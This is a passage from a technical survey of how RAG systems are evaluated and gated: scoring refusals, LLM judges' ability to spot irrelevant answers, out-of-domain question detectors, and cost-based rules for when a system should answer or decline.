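No model declined more than 31.1% of the questions it should have declined, and none refused more than 3.3% of the other questions, so these models erred heavily towards answering. The results may not hold for models of 2026, since the Qwen3.5-Plus agents described earlier declined most questions when their evidence was missing. Later tests have built on these scores, including *RefusalBench* (2025), which combines them with a classification of each refusal.

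A single scale can also cover relevance, correctness and refusals. *RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* (2025), a paper by one team in a competition for RAG systems, includes a judge prompt with four levels. A correct answer with nothing irrelevant scores 2, a useful answer that may include irrelevant material scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a response that doesn't answer the question at all scores −1. This scale puts the flu reply below an honest refusal, while Ragas ranks them the other way round. A relevant but false answer has no obvious place on the scale, because it answers the question but isn't useful.

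The table compares how these methods would treat the two replies to the flu question. Some entries are inferred from the scoring rules.

| Score | "You can get both vaccines at one visit" | "I could not find this in the documents" |
|---|---|---|
| Ragas faithfulness | 1 | Depends on how the model treats the statement |
| Ragas answer relevancy, later code | 0.57 (invented similarities) | 0 |
| RAGBench adherence | Pass | Pass |
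| *EnterpriseRAG* refusal check | Fail | Pass |
| FACTS Grounding | Inaccurate | Probably inaccurate |
| GaRAGe | Ineligible, and a missed refusal | A correct refusal |
| LiveRAG team's scale | −1 | 0 |

### How well LLM judges detect irrelevance

Most of these scores depend on a language model detecting that an answer misses the question, and the evidence that models can do this is weaker than it looks. Es and colleagues compared their Ragas relevance score with human judgement on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. Given two answers, the score rated the annotators' choice higher 78% of the time. Scores from 0 to 10 requested directly from ChatGPT matched the annotators' choice only 52% of the time, close to chance. The Ragas faithfulness score matched human judgement 95% of the time.

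The 78% figure, though, comes from a test of whether the score could tell a full answer from a partial one, which can be a subtle difference. Es and colleagues produced the less relevant answer in each pair by asking ChatGPT to answer "in an incomplete manner". They did not test the score on complete, true statements about something other than what was asked.

Muller and colleagues included that case among their sixteen types of test. The passages are off-topic, and the answer repeats them faithfully. A good judge should give the answer the lowest mark for relevancy and full marks for faithfulness, and record that the system should have declined to answer. The flu reply is almost the same case, but its passages are at least related to the question.

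GPT-4 gave an acceptable relevancy score in 91.7% of all the tests, compared with 98.3% for human annotators. The figures were 90.3% for Llama-3 70B, 88.9% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 79.2% for GPT-4o. The low figure for GPT-4o is a concern because Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues and Sorodoc and colleagues both used that model as a judge, although with different prompts.

Even these figures don't show how often a judge detects an irrelevant answer. Only two of the sixteen test types, or 18 of the 144 tests, call for a low relevancy score. In the rest, the judge should give full marks or mark the score as not applicable. A judge that missed every irrelevant answer and got everything else right would still pass 126 tests, or 87.5%. Any number of GPT-4's twelve errors, from none to all, could be irrelevant answers it missed.

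High correlation with another judge doesn't guarantee accurate scores either. On a separate set of answers, Muller and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Prometheus 2 7B, an open model built for evaluation, and with a version of Llama-3 8B that they had trained on GPT-4's judgements. The two small models' relevancy scores correlated with GPT-4's about equally well, at 0.60 and 0.62, but Prometheus passed 72.2% of the relevancy tests and the trained Llama passed 88.9%. A judge can rank answers in roughly the right order and still give a 2 or 3 to an answer that deserves a 1.

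The 2026 health experiment is a more recent comparison of an LLM judge with human raters. Both gave lower relevance scores on out-of-domain questions, though the judge's scores dropped more. The judge seems good enough to detect a difference between groups of answers. But a developer who wants to block individual replies needs to know whether the judge and the raters gave low scores to the same answers, and averages don't show that.

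Friel and colleagues' results suggest why judging relevance is hard. They labelled the passages for 40 questions by hand and compared their labels with GPT-4's. The labels agreed 94% of the time on which sentences an answer had used, but only 78% of the time on which sentences were useful for answering the question. A judge can find the sentences an answer used by comparing two texts, but to find the useful ones it has to work out what would answer the question, and nearly everything a retriever returns looks related.

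### Points for declining

An evaluation that includes out-of-domain questions needs a rule for scoring refusals. Plain accuracy gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including a refusal. If a system has a probability $p$ of being right, answering scores $p$ on average and refusing scores 0, so guessing gives a higher expected score whenever $p$ is above zero.

CRAG, a RAG benchmark from 2024, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a missing one and −1 for a wrong one. Answering then earns

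$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above one half. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, answering pays only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

At a cost of 4, for example, the system should be at least 80% sure.

The choice of scoring rule can change which system ranks higher. When Zeng and colleagues removed the supporting passages, the agent with hybrid search gave 10.5 right and 12.8 wrong answers per 100 questions, averaged over the three datasets, while LogicalRAG gave 9.0 right and 8.3 wrong. The hybrid agent is ahead on accuracy, but under CRAG's rule it scores −2.3 and LogicalRAG scores 0.7.

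CRAG's rule can still reward guessing. The same model answered about 51% of questions correctly from memory, averaged over the three datasets. If it had answered everything and got the other 49% wrong, it would have scored about 2 points per 100 questions, more than either agent and more than a system that always declined. This comparison is rough because the samples differed. But with a penalty of only 1 point, a model with slightly better than even odds of being right scores higher on average by answering without evidence than by declining, and that threshold is surely too low for medical advice.

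The rule also has only one penalty. When a judge scores answers against a key, the flu reply counts as wrong and costs as much as a dangerous falsehood. An evaluator who cares about the difference could charge $a$ for an irrelevant answer and $c$ for a false one. If these happen at rates $i$ and $f$, answering earns

$$p - a\,i - c\,f$$

If two systems each answer half the questions correctly, but one gives irrelevant replies to the rest and the other gives false ones, CRAG's rule scores both at 0. With hypothetical penalties of 0.5 for an irrelevant reply and 4 for a false one, the first system would average 0.25 per question and the second −1.5.

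Some evaluations score refusals with F1 instead, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of the system's refusals that were right, and recall is the share of the questions it should have declined that it did decline:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In GaRAGe, GPT-4o's rates correspond to about 133 correct refusals and 45 needless ones. Its refusals therefore had a precision of about 75%, a recall of 31% and an F1 of 0.44.

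The F1 score for refusals depends on which questions the evaluator thinks a system should refuse. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) includes only questions that neither the retrieved context nor the model's own knowledge answers correctly. A model that answers correctly from memory does well under that definition, but a health department that wants every answer to come from its documents would count that as a failure.

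### When the labels are wrong about what is answerable

To score a refusal as right or wrong, an evaluator must know whether the retrieved passages contained the answer. CRAG avoids this requirement by giving every refusal a 0. Other evaluations use gold documents, which benchmark makers usually list as the relevant documents for each question. If a search returns none of them, the evaluator assumes that the passages are insufficient and that the system should decline.

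*Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) shows that this assumption becomes less reliable as retrieval improves. In one example, someone asks why glucose meters detect glucose but not other sugars. The retriever returns a passage explaining that the meters rely on an enzyme specific to glucose. The benchmark labels that passage irrelevant, although the gold document contains the same text word for word. It therefore marks a model wrong for using the passage to answer correctly and right for declining to answer.

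To measure how common this is, Kochergin and Konovalov ran four retrievers on 858 questions from RECOR, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations. An LLM judge, phi-4, assessed whether the top five documents supported the main point of the reference answer. The table shows how often the shortcut was right when it classified a set of documents as insufficient, excluding cases the judge rated partly sufficient. Retrieval quality is scored from 0 to 1.

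| Retriever | Retrieval quality | Precision of the shortcut (phi-4) | Precision (blind audit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords, latest message only | .18 | .68 | .70 |
| Keywords, whole conversation | .44 | .44 | .62 |
| Keywords, with expanded queries | .55 | .18 | .23 |
| Expanded queries plus vectors | .59 | .10 | .21 |

With the weakest retriever, 375 of the sets without a gold document were actually insufficient, and 173 contained the answer. With expanded queries, only 30 were insufficient and 133 contained the answer. A system that answered those 133 questions correctly would lose marks on all of them.

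Precision fell partly because a better retriever leaves fewer insufficient sets to find, which lowers precision even for a label with a constant error rate. Kochergin and Konovalov therefore also calculated the share of insufficient sets that the shortcut caught, minus the share of sufficient sets that it wrongly flagged. This difference doesn't depend on how common insufficient sets are, but it also fell, from .52 to .15.

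Two checks tested whether phi-4 was too lenient and accepted any document on the right subject. In the first, Claude Opus 5.5 audited 250 document sets without knowing the retriever or the benchmark's label. It found roughly twice the precision that phi-4 did for the best retriever, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain, though not its direction. In the second, Kochergin and Konovalov gave phi-4 documents retrieved for other conversations on the same subject, and it accepted only 4.1% of them. Four smaller judges accepted between 7% and 31%.

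They also tested whether another model could use the documents. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, correctly answered 62–67% of the questions for which phi-4 had found the answer in documents outside the gold list. It answered 23–30% correctly when phi-4 had judged the documents insufficient, and 1% with no documents. The last figure is low because the model declined nearly every question without documents, as instructed, but it still shows that the correct answers depended on having the documents.

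RECOR may exaggerate the problem, because it deliberately includes documents that resemble the gold ones, and some of these contain the answer. On MTRAG, where people chose the relevant passages and no such documents were added, precision fell less, from .72 to .50, but this still means that half the shortcut's "insufficient" labels were wrong with the better retrievers. GaRAGe avoids this error because its annotators read the passages that the models received.

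Bad labels can also make the wrong detector look best. Kochergin and Konovalov compared two ways of spotting insufficient documents: Qwen3-4B's own estimate of whether it could answer, and the retriever's similarity score, which ignores whether the text contains an answer. They measured each by the chance that it would rank a sufficient set above an insufficient one, where .50 is guessing. With keyword search over the whole conversation and labels from the shortcut, the retriever's score reached .73, compared with .63 for the best of three models. When the labels came from phi-4's reading of the documents, Qwen3-4B beat the retriever's score, reaching .74. The retriever's score had looked good because the shortcut records whether the search found a listed document, which a search score predicts well.

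## Detecting out-of-domain questions and irrelevant answers

A running system has to separate good answers from bad ones before the user reads them, whereas an evaluation can do so afterwards. The system can check the question when it arrives, compare the question with the retrieved passages, or check the draft answer before sending it. Later checks can use more information but take longer, and each of the three misses some failures.

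| What the check sees | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The question | A question unlike those the documents answer | A familiar-sounding question whose answer is missing |
| The question and the passages | Passages that don't contain an answer | A model that misreads good passages |
| The question and the draft answer | A reply that doesn't address the question | A relevant reply that is false |

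### Measuring distance from the documents

In *Simple Methods Defend RAG Systems Well Against Real-World Attacks* (2025), an earlier version of their 2026 paper, Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues built several detectors that check only the question. They assume that a knowledge base's vectors fill only part of the available space, so an out-of-domain question's vector should fall outside it.

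The embedding model gives each text a vector of 768 numbers. Principal component analysis then finds new axes, called components, for the document vectors. The first component is the direction in which the documents vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all earlier ones. The researchers keep the top 200 components and select $m$ of them in one of two ways.

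One way to choose components is to take the $m$ with the most variation. But the direction in which vaccine documents differ most from one another may not be the one that separates them from questions about flu. The other way uses example questions from inside and outside the domain. For each component, a t-test compares the average positions of the two groups, and the researchers keep the $m$ components with the lowest p-values. The two methods choose quite different components. In one COVID-19 test, only four of the t-test's 15 components were among the top 15 for variation.

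The detector then projects the question's vector $\mathbf{e}_q$ onto the selected components:

$$\mathbf{e}'_q = \mathbf{e}_q\, PC_m^{T}$$

The result is a list of $m$ numbers, the question's position along each component. A neighbourhood rule draws a ball, cube or box around this point and finds the training questions inside it. It accepts the new question if most of them are in-domain, and rejects it as out-of-domain if the shape is empty. Alternatively, a classifier learns a boundary from all the training questions. The researchers tried logistic regression, a support vector machine (SVM) and a Gaussian mixture model, which represents groups of points as overlapping clouds. They also adapted a more elaborate method called neural collapse, which retrains a language model to pull in-domain questions into tight clusters and push other questions away from them.

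These detectors work well when the out-of-domain questions come from other subjects. The best reached an accuracy of .985 on COVID-19 questions mixed with questions about subjects such as chess and cooking. Reducing the number of dimensions saves computation but doesn't seem to explain the high accuracy. Across 16 domains, a nearest-neighbour method that used all 768 dimensions averaged .952, compared with .954 for the best classifier that used selected components.

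### A score that rejecting everything would match

Accuracy fell sharply on the 201 hand-labelled messages from the 4chan attack. The table gives results for components chosen by variation. For the last two columns, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues trained the detectors on COVID-19 questions and hostile queries written by GPT-4o. The bottom row is calculated on the assumption that the first two test sets were half in-domain.

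| Detector | Questions from other subjects | GPT-4o's hostile queries | Labelled 4chan messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | .942 | .937 | .682 |
| Cube | .937 | .937 | .766 |
| Box | .850 | .937 | .766 |
| Logistic regression | .981 | .903 | .582 |
| SVM | .985 | .903 | .597 |
| Gaussian mixture | .937 | .806 | .607 |
| Neural collapse | not tested | .940 | .622 |
| Reject everything | about .50 | about .50 | .766 |

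The cube and the box found no training question near any message, so they rejected every message and match the bottom row exactly.

Choosing components by t-test gave scores from .512 to .771. The box scored highest, with 155 correct decisions, one more than rejecting every message would give. The ball scored .761, or 153 correct. Only one message had a neighbour, and the ball wrongly accepted it. So none of the detectors was much use for picking out the 47 messages the knowledge base could answer.

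The same problem affects other high scores in the study. In some tests, every message was labelled out-of-domain, so rejecting everything would have scored 1.0. Neighbourhood rules scored between .99 and 1.0 on these tests, but in many of them fewer than 1% of the messages had a neighbour. A developer should always compare a detector with a rule that rejects everything, and check how many legitimate questions the detector accepts.

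The neighbourhood rules did badly on that second measure. In the rating experiment, where GPT-4o had reworded 150 in-domain questions, the ball accepted 73 of them, the cube 64 and the box 50. The earlier tests may have hidden this weakness because their COVID-19 questions closely resembled the training questions. On the set with GPT-4o's hostile queries, the cube reached .937 with a radius of only 0.01, so it could accept only questions almost identical to a training question on the selected components. The rules would often reject questions that real users phrase in a new way.

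### Testing whether a question fits

Li and colleagues control the loss of legitimate questions directly. They start from questions that the knowledge base can answer and test whether a new question could plausibly belong with them. The test needs a number $t(q)$ that is larger for less familiar questions. The simplest choice is the similarity to the closest passage, with the sign reversed:

$$t(q) = -\max_{d \in D} S(E(d), E(q))$$

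If $Q_I$ is the set of known answerable questions, the test estimates how unusual the new one is by counting how many of them have a value no larger than its own:

$$\hat{F}(q) = \frac{1 + \#\{q_i \in Q_I : t(q_i) \le t(q)\}}{1 + |Q_I|}$$

The p-value is $1 - \hat{F}(q)$, and the test rejects the question if the p-value is at or below a chosen level, such as 5%. Suppose a health department has a sample of 99 answerable questions, and the flu question is further from the documents than 97 of them. Then $\hat{F} = 98/100$, the p-value is .02, and the system rejects the question. If it were further away than only 60 of them, the p-value would be .39 and the system would accept it. At the 5% level, the test should reject about 5% of answerable questions, provided that future users ask questions like those in the sample. The test does not guarantee that the system will catch any particular share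 of unanswerable questions.

How well the closest-passage score detects out-of-knowledge questions, which the documents can't answer, depends on how close those questions are to the documents. Li and colleagues used two medical knowledge bases, one of textbooks and one of PubMed research abstracts. The table shows the chance that the score ranks an out-of-knowledge question as less familiar than an in-knowledge one. A value of .50 is no better than guessing.

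| Source of out-of-knowledge questions | Textbooks | PubMed abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | .9999 | .9994 |
| WikiQA (general web searches) | .998 | .994 |
| MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) | .946 | .829 |
| MMLU (medical exam questions) | .854 | .744 |
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | .968 | .657 |

The test separates medical questions from general knowledge questions almost perfectly but makes more errors on other medical questions. Some of these errors may come from labelling questions by source. PubMed abstracts can probably answer many questions about biomedical research, so it would be correct to classify those questions as in-domain.

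A new service may have no record of answerable questions, so Li and colleagues also had GPT-3.5-turbo write questions from the documents. Thresholds set with these synthetic questions gave error rates close to those set with real ones when the out-of-knowledge questions were about general knowledge. The 5% limit is no longer guaranteed with synthetic questions, because users may phrase questions differently from a language model.

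The best embedding model for finding passages may not be the best for deciding which questions to reject. MedCPT, a model trained on biomedical searches, led to the highest accuracy on medical exam questions but was the worst of six models at detecting out-of-knowledge questions.

A version of the test that works on groups of questions can show when a knowledge base no longer matches what people ask. It compares the distribution of scores in a recent batch with the distribution for known answerable questions. With 50 questions in each group, it always detected the change when 30% of the new batch came from CommonsenseQA, but medical exam questions from MMLU had to make up 60% of the batch. If a vaccine chatbot began to receive many flu questions, the change would probably be closer to the MMLU case.

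### Close to a document that lacks the answer

The ELOQ dataset shows the limit of checks that measure only a question's distance from the document collection. Peng and colleagues wrote its out-of-scope questions from news articles that don't answer them, then used each question to search 2,000 articles. Across five retrievers, the source article ranked first for 46–56% of the questions and in the top ten for 75–85%. A high rank doesn't prove that an article is close to the question, since some article must come first, but a question that retrieves its source article is unlikely to be far from the collection. A system has to check the article's content to find out that the answer is missing.

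Peng and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. One was to prompt a language model with the question and the article. The other was to train a small classifier on the model's internal state after it had processed both. To get that state, they added a token with no learned meaning to the end of the input and used the vector that the model computed there. They trained the classifier on part of a set of about 19,000 automatically labelled questions and tested on 216 that people had checked.

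The classifiers beat direct prompting for all three models tested. Using a classifier with Llama 3.2 3B was about as accurate as prompting Llama 3.1 70B, which is more than 20 times larger. Peng and colleagues conclude that models can hold the information needed to detect a missing answer and still fail to report that the answer is missing when asked.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to prompting, though. Peng and colleagues prompted the model to check whether the question mentioned people, places, organisations or other entities absent from the document. This check would miss the flu question if the passage mentioned flu, because the question would contain no new entity. The classifier could learn other signs from its training examples. Peng and colleagues also used the same prompt to filter the questions they generated, which probably favoured questions with unfamiliar names, so both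 methods might do worse on questions like the one about flu.

The wording of the answering prompt also had a large effect. Given an out-of-scope question and its article, Llama 3.3 70B pointed out the missing information 71% of the time with a basic prompt and 92% with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-3.5's rate rose from 14% to 61%. Peng and colleagues attribute the improvement in larger models to reasoning, but the second prompt also told the model to point out when the document couldn't answer the question. That instruction is easy to add and could by itself account for much of the gain.

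### Combining sufficient context with confidence

A sufficiency rater is a language model that reads a question and its passages and labels whether the passages are sufficient to answer the question. Joren and colleagues tested raters on 115 difficult examples labelled by people. In many of these, the passages were about the right person or thing but didn't contain the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 93% of the time when given instructions and one worked example, and 87% of the time without the example.

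Their cheaper alternative, a 24-billion-parameter model called FLAMe, reached 88%. It accepts only short inputs, so Joren and colleagues split the passages into chunks and counted the context as sufficient if any chunk was. The published rates imply that 53 of the 115 examples had insufficient context. FLAMe wrongly classified ten of those as sufficient, and Gemini four. Chunking could also cause FLAMe to classify sufficient context as insufficient when an answer combines facts from two chunks.

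Joren and colleagues combine the rater's label with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, so as not to lose the correct answers that models give without sufficient context. For commercial models, they ask for the two most likely answers with a probability for each and keep the more likely one. For open models, they sample 20 answers and ask the model five times whether the answer is correct, which takes much more computation.

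A logistic regression then learns how much weight to give each signal. Joren and colleagues train it to predict wrong answers. Written instead as the chance of a right one, the model is

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 s + b_2 c)}}$$

where $s$ is 1 for sufficient context and 0 otherwise, $c$ is the model's confidence, and the $b$ values come from training on graded answers. The system answers if the result is above a chosen threshold.

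Suppose training gave $b_0 = -2$, $b_1 = 1$ and $b_2 = 3$ (invented values), and the threshold is 0.6. For the flu question, the context is insufficient, but the model may be 90% confident from its own training. The score is then 0.67, so it answers. For the fibromyalgia question, the context is also insufficient and the model is only 50% confident, so the score is 0.38 and it declines. With sufficient context and the same confidence, the score would be 0.62 and it would answer.

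Adding the sufficiency label helped most on HotpotQA. For Gemma 27B, it raised accuracy among answered questions by more than 10% over confidence alone when the system answered only the questions it was predicted most likely to get right. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was more than 5% when the system answered about 70% of all questions. On Musique, Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time overall, and the sufficiency label had no weight in the regression.

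The method suits an operator who wants as many right answers as possible. The regression is trained on answers labeled right only if they match the answer key, so it learns to avoid both false answers and true but irrelevant ones. But it will also let the model answer the flu question from memory, so a health department that wants every answer to come from its documents would have to require sufficient context as well.

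Joren and colleagues also tried training models to say "I don't know". These models often gave more right answers, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they declined. With a separate check, an operator can change the threshold without retraining the model that writes the answers.

### Checking the draft answer

A draft can fail to answer the question even when the passages are sufficient, and detecting this requires checking the draft itself. The prompt that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues wrote for their relevance judge could serve as such a check. It contains the question and the answer, with instructions to give a score from 1 to 5 and a short explanation, so it needs neither the passages nor a reference answer. A system could send drafts that score 4 or 5 and otherwise search again or decline to answer. The flu reply should score 1 or 2.

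Choosing the cut-off is difficult, partly because refusals can get middling scores. The averages in the health study imply that the judge gave the study's three one-line refusals a mean relevance between 3 and 4. A refusal could therefore outscore a poor answer. A cut-off of 4 would probably block the refusal, but this matters little if the system then declines to answer anyway. The judge can also give lower scores than people do. For 13 replies to 4chan messages that GPT-4o had answered only after repeated attempts, the judge's mean relevance score was 2.77, compared with 3.88 from human raters. With so few replies, this only suggests that a strict cut-off may block answers people would accept.

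Worked examples can make a judge more reliable. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to detect whether a response acknowledged that a question was unanswerable. Its accuracy on 113 responses rose from 87.6% to 97.3% when they added examples to the prompt, and to 98.2% when they took a majority vote over three runs. A relevance check may not do as well, because an irrelevant answer is harder to spot than an admission that the answer is missing.

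A relevance check can't catch a reply that addresses the question but is false, so a system also needs a groundedness check. *RAGulator* (Poey, Liu and Zhong, 2025) describes small, fast detectors that flag generated text unsupported by its sources.

Some evidence that reading the response helps comes from a related problem, detecting unusual or unsafe requests. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) uses the prompt and the model's response together to do this. It outperformed earlier methods on three safety benchmarks, raising F1 by up to 6.3 points, from .871 to .934. Those benchmarks concern safety, so the result doesn't show how well the method would find questions that a knowledge base can't answer.

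The main drawback of a draft check is delay. A question check can run during the search, but a draft check can't begin until the model has finished writing. If writing took three seconds and checking took two, for example, the user would wait five seconds for an approved answer, and ten if the system had to write and check a second draft. The system also can't display the answer word by word as the model writes it, because the user would read an irrelevant reply before the check could stop it. A small classifier that checks only the question would add hardly any noticeable delay.

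The benefit is harder to measure, because the judge that filters the answers can't also be used to evaluate them. In the health study, the judge gave 58% of the COVID-19 answers a 5 for relevance. A system that sent only those answers would have perfect relevance by the judge's scores, even if users found some of them irrelevant. A fair test would have people rate both the answers that passed the filter and those that failed.

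### What two gates did to the health chatbot's answers

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues ran their question checks on the 300 COVID-19 queries from the rating experiment, for which they already had scored answers. This makes it possible to work out which answers users would have received if the system had used the checks to block some of the questions.

The best small classifier was a Gaussian mixture model trained on COVID-19 questions and GPT-4o's hostile queries. It accepted 134 of the 150 in-domain questions and rejected 48 of the 150 out-of-domain ones. GPT-4o, given the stored questions and the hostile queries in its prompt, accepted 126 of the in-domain questions and rejected 89 of the out-of-domain ones.

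The average relevance of the answers that get through is a weighted mean of the two groups that the gate accepts. For the small classifier, the judge's mean was 4.66 for the 134 in-domain answers and 4.41 for the 102 out-of-domain answers that it missed:

$$\frac{134 \times 4.66 + 102 \times 4.41}{236} \approx 4.55$$

The table shows the same calculation for GPT-4o and for a hypothetical gate that follows the domain labels perfectly. The paper does not report any of these combined means.

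| Gate | Questions classified correctly | Coverage | Relevance (judge) | Relevance (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 4.37 | 4.54 |
| Small classifier | 61% | 79% | 4.55 | 4.66 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 62% | 4.64 | 4.68 |
| Perfect domain labels | 100% | 50% | 4.61 | 4.70 |

Both gates improved relevance slightly. The small classifier blocked about a fifth of the questions, which raised the judge's relevance score by 0.18 points. GPT-4o blocked a further sixth, which raised the score by another 0.09, but those extra refusals raised the human ratings by only 0.02.

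Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues describe the small classifier as comparable to GPT-4o, at much lower cost and with less delay. That is reasonable for the relevance of the answers that get through, but generous for sorting questions by domain, since GPT-4o classified 33 more of them correctly. With another prompt, GPT-4o accepted 137 in-domain questions and caught 73 out-of-domain ones, both more than the classifier did. The researchers picked the classifier because it did best on these 300 questions, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

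The answers to the 102 out-of-domain questions that the classifier missed were judged more relevant than those to the 48 it caught (4.41 compared with 3.54), as in the human ratings. The same was true of every other detector tested on these questions. On in-domain questions, the answers to the 16 that the classifier rejected also scored lower, averaging 4.19 compared with 4.66 for those it accepted. This did not hold for every detector, since the 43 in-domain questions that the SVM rejected had slightly better answers than those it accepted.

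Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues suggest that even when a gate misclassifies a question, the model tends to give a safer and more useful response, which reduces the risk. The result does mean that the gate's misses do less harm than one would expect from their number. But the model answered all 300 questions whatever the gate decided, so the better answers must be due to the questions, not the gate.

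Another reading is that the domain label is a poor proxy for a bad answer. Some of the missed questions were probably among the 35 or so that the knowledge base could answer. Suppose the classifier accepted all 35, and their answers were as relevant as the in-domain average of 4.61. The other 67 missed questions would then average

$$\frac{102 \times 4.41 - 35 \times 4.61}{67} \approx 4.31$$

This is still far above 3.54, so wrong labels can't explain the whole difference. Many questions that really were outside the knowledge base must have received relevant answers, perhaps because the model corrected a false claim or answered from its training data.

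The row for perfect domain labels supports this reading. GPT-4o's gate misclassified 85 of the 300 questions, yet it answered more questions than the perfect gate and gave slightly more relevant answers by the judge's scores. On the human ratings, the perfect gate was ahead by only 0.02 points over GPT-4o and 0.04 over the small classifier, and its coverage was 12 and 29 percentage points lower, respectively. Improving a gate's accuracy on domain labels could therefore mean refusing many questions that would have received good answers.

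An operator who mainly wants relevant answers should train and test a gate on the quality of the answers rather than on whether questions are labeled out-of-domain. The label is still useful to an operator who needs answers to come from approved documents, because a relevant answer to a truly out-of-domain question must draw on something other than those documents.

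## When a system should answer, redirect, decline or defer

Whether a system needs a gate, and what it should do with the questions the gate stops, depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

### The argument for a separate gate

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues argue that a system with a fixed knowledge base needs a check outside the language model. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

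1. Questions the knowledge base can't support get less relevant answers.
2. Checks on correctness miss this, because most of those answers are true.
3. An irrelevant answer is worse than no answer.
4. A model's built-in safeguards screen for harm, so they let harmless out-of-domain questions through.
5. Having a large language model judge every question is too slow and expensive.

The conclusion is that operators should put a small, fast detector in front of the system.

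The first premise is well supported for the COVID-19 questions and less so for the substance use questions. The second holds when a checker looks at each statement separately, which a running system has to do because it has no answer key. But correctness also fell when GPT-4o answered the substance use questions, so a good fact-checker might have caught some of those failures.

The third premise is a value judgement. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues write that a fluent but irrelevant response can do more harm in high-stakes settings than an abstention, but they did not test this. The claim is easy to believe for the person with fibromyalgia, who may take a remark about chronic illness as a yes to their question. The flu reply, however, mostly wastes the user's time.

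The fourth premise is right about content filters, which aren't designed to block a question about flu. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also report that hostile out-of-domain queries got past GPT-4o's own safeguards, but this is weak evidence because their prompt told the model not to refuse. Models can also decline because evidence is missing, as the Qwen3.5-Plus agents usually did.

A GPT-4o check took 3.2 seconds per question, while the small classifiers took about 26 microseconds, not counting the time to compute the question's vector. Operators can also choose something between the two, such as a small language model that reads the question and the passages.

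If all five premises hold, a system needs some cheap check on relevance. They don't show that the check should see only the question.

### Objections to the gate

Many out-of-domain questions get good answers. The replies to the 4chan messages averaged 4.37 out of 5 for relevance, and a gate would have blocked good and bad replies alike. One argument for the gate is that the average hides a minority of replies that missed badly. Another is that a health department can't vouch for an answer from the model's training. The second argument is sound if the department has promised to answer only from approved documents, but it supports requiring grounded answers and would apply even if every reply were relevant.

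One could argue that checking the draft answer is better than using a gate, since the check judges the reply itself and doesn't have to guess from the question. The gate is faster and cheaper, though, and it can send doubtful questions for a draft check instead of refusing them. Those users would wait longer, but none would lose a good answer just because the gate misjudged the question. However, questions the gate wrongly accepts would skip the second check, and the classifier in the health study accepted 102 of the 150 4chan messages.

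The last objection is that users who are refused an answer may give up or ask a less reliable source. The strictest detector in the health study would have turned away 100 of the 150 in-domain questions, all of which probably had an approved answer. An operator can loosen the detector, but then more irrelevant answers get through. To choose a setting, the operator has to quantify the harm from each kind of mistake.

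### A rule with two probabilities

C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. Such a machine can reject a character and leave it for a person to read, which is now called the reject option. Suppose a mistake costs 1 and a rejection costs $d$. A machine with probability $p$ of being right loses $1-p$ on average by guessing, so it should guess only when

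$$1 - p < d$$

This rule accounts for only one kind of mistake, but a RAG answer can be false, irrelevant or both. The table gives an invented payoff for each outcome, and declining scores −0.1.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevant** | +1 | −5 |
| **Irrelevant** | −0.5 | −2 |

A relevant but false answer costs the most because the user is likely to act on it. Let $r$ be the chance that the answer is relevant and $t$ the chance that it is true. If the two are independent, answering is worth on average

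$$V = r\,\big[t - 5(1-t)\big] + (1-r)\,\big[-0.5t - 2(1-t)\big]$$

With $t = 0.95$, the first bracket is 0.70 and the second is −0.575, so

$$V = 0.70\,r - 0.575\,(1-r) = 1.275\,r - 0.575$$

Answering beats declining when $V$ is above −0.1, which requires $r$ to be above $0.475/1.275$, or about 0.37.

A system that checked only for truth would answer all of these questions. An answer with a 10% chance of being relevant would pass the check and score −0.45 on average, while declining would score −0.1. Checking only for relevance also fails, because even an answer that is certain to be relevant needs a better than 82% chance of being true to score higher than declining.

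A single estimate of whether an answer is both relevant and true isn't enough either. Suppose one answer has $r = 0.5$ and $t = 0.9$, and another has $r = 0.9$ and $t = 0.5$. Each has a 45% chance of being both, but the first is worth −0.125 and the second −1.925. The second is worth less because it will usually address the question but be false half the time.

Independence is a convenient assumption but probably a poor one. When the passages lack the answer, a relevant reply has to come from the model's training or a guess, while an irrelevant reply can repeat approved text. Suppose 40% of replies are relevant, 87.5% of those are true, and every irrelevant reply is true. Overall, 95% of replies are still true. Treating relevance and truth as independent gives a value of −0.065, slightly better than declining. The actual value is

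$$0.4 \times 0.25 + 0.6 \times (-0.5) = -0.20$$

so the system should decline. A developer who wants to use the rule should therefore measure truth separately for relevant and irrelevant answers. An average over all answers, like the correctness scores in the health study, can look reassuring while the relevant ones are much less reliable.

### How the costs change the answer

The same rule leads to very different decisions for a film chatbot and a medical one. Suppose the film chatbot's payoffs are +1 for an answer that is relevant and true, −1 for relevant and false, −0.2 for irrelevant and true, and −0.5 for irrelevant and false. Suppose the medical chatbot's payoffs, in the same order, are +1, −20, −1 and −5. Declining still has a payoff of −0.1 for both. The table shows the minimum probability of relevance at which each system should answer.

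| Chance that the answer is true | Film chatbot | First example | Medical chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.13 | 0.52 | Never answer |
| 95% | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.51 |

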